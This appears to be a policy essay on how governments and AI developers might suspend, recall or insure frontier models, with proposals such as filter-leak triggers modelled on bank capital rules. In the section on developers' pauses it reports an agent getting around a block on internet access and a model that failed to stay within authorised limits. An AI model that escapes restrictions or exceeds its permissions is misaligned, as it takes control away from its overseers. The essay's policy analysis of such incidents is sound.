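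Commerce most likely acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner anywhere. The legal tool also suited the problem badly, because the order as written let Americans continue to use the model, and a way around a model's safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

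On 26 June, Commerce allowed named companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that members of both parties demanded an explanation and asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to, and that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the administration's voluntary testing process.

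The improvised power's one advantage was speed. If the government had been right about the danger, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. But acting quickly doesn't require secrecy. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to state its reasons in writing, specify what would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also bar the president and every agency from using any other route to stop a model because of catastrophic risk. The bill wouldn't have guaranteed Anthropic a quick court hearing, though, because the entire suspension was shorter than a 45-day provisional order.

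Customers also had no protection when Fable was withdrawn on a Friday evening. They waited more than two weeks to get it back, though many could use Anthropic's older models instead. By contrast, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, depositors could reach their money on Monday because the government moved the accounts to a temporary bank. An AI law could require developers to keep an older, safer model ready for customers such as hospitals in case the government suspends the newest one.

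### The developers' own pauses

Developers stopped more work in 2026 than any government did. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a block on internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

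These pauses covered training and internal use, which a ban on sales wouldn't stop. The companies also knew about the problems before any regulator could have.

A company that pauses its own development also decides when it is safe to restart, and it benefits from restarting. Anthropic's safety policy once promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened this promise so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A legal power to stop all developers with the same problem would remove much of the competitive pressure not to pause. The law could also require a developer that pauses for safety reasons to tell the regulator why, and to show what it has changed before restarting.

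### Recall and open weights

A developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests couldn't remove the copies people had already made.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have the same limit. They would extend to fine-tuned versions of a banned model and, in many cases, to new models trained on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

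The Fable suspension is also a good argument for open models, since no government can switch them off overnight for a paying customer. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects Chinese models, especially open ones, to become an attractive back-up for some uses. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine its internal workings. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent wants more open American models because he sees them as a defence against regulatory capture by the largest companies.

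These benefits are real for most models, but they don't outweigh the inability to correct a mistake when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator could require the developer of such a model to offer it only through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. Misuse during that period would give the regulator evidence, and defenders would have time to repair the software flaws the model can find. If rivals abroad publish an equally capable model within those months, which is quite possible, the delay will have provided little more than some extra time.

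### Liability and insurance

Bessent objects to giving AI companies a "blank check on liability". His argument has merit because a court can make a developer pay for harm that no regulator foresaw, and the developer can choose the cheapest way to prevent such harm.

Bessent also told Congress that the companies want a liability waiver in return for slowing down. That poorly describes Anthropic's position. FedScoop reports that Amodei's request concerned only certain safety conversations, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The claim fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

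Liability gives too weak an incentive when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, has $40 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected damage is $4 billion a year, but Alder expects to pay only $400 million because it would go bankrupt first. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $400 million a year on removing the risk, a tenth of the expected damage.

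Compulsory insurance would help with smaller losses. If AI agents regularly break into other companies' systems, insurers can estimate the cost, pay the victims and charge less to developers with better controls. They can't do this for an unprecedented catastrophe that might hit thousands of their customers at once. In late 2025 several US insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

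The insurance system for American nuclear reactors offers a partial solution. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per reactor. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Sharing the bill gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Ten AI developers that each pledged $5 billion could cover $50 billion, far more than a commercial insurer would. But the nuclear law caps the operators' total liability, and Bessent would presumably reject a cap for AI.

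### A substitute for bank capital

A bank's capital absorbs losses, and regulators step in when it falls too low. Under a 1991 US law, a bank whose capital ratio falls below set levels faces increasingly strict limits on dividends and growth. If the ratio falls far enough, regulators must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days.

A liability pool could pay some of the costs, although no realistic pool would cover an epidemic. Automatic triggers are easier to copy from financial regulation. Outside testers could regularly send Alder's filters a new set of dangerous requests. If more than 1% got through, Alder would have to tell the regulator and start repairing the filters. Above 2%, it couldn't add customers or give the model new tools. Above 5%, it would have to withdraw the model from the public until it had repaired the filters.

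The percentages would be arbitrary at first, and the regulator would need different measures for theft and for agents that exceed their permissions. But developers would probably try to stay well below the limits, as banks usually hold more capital than the minimum. The regulator also wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before acting.
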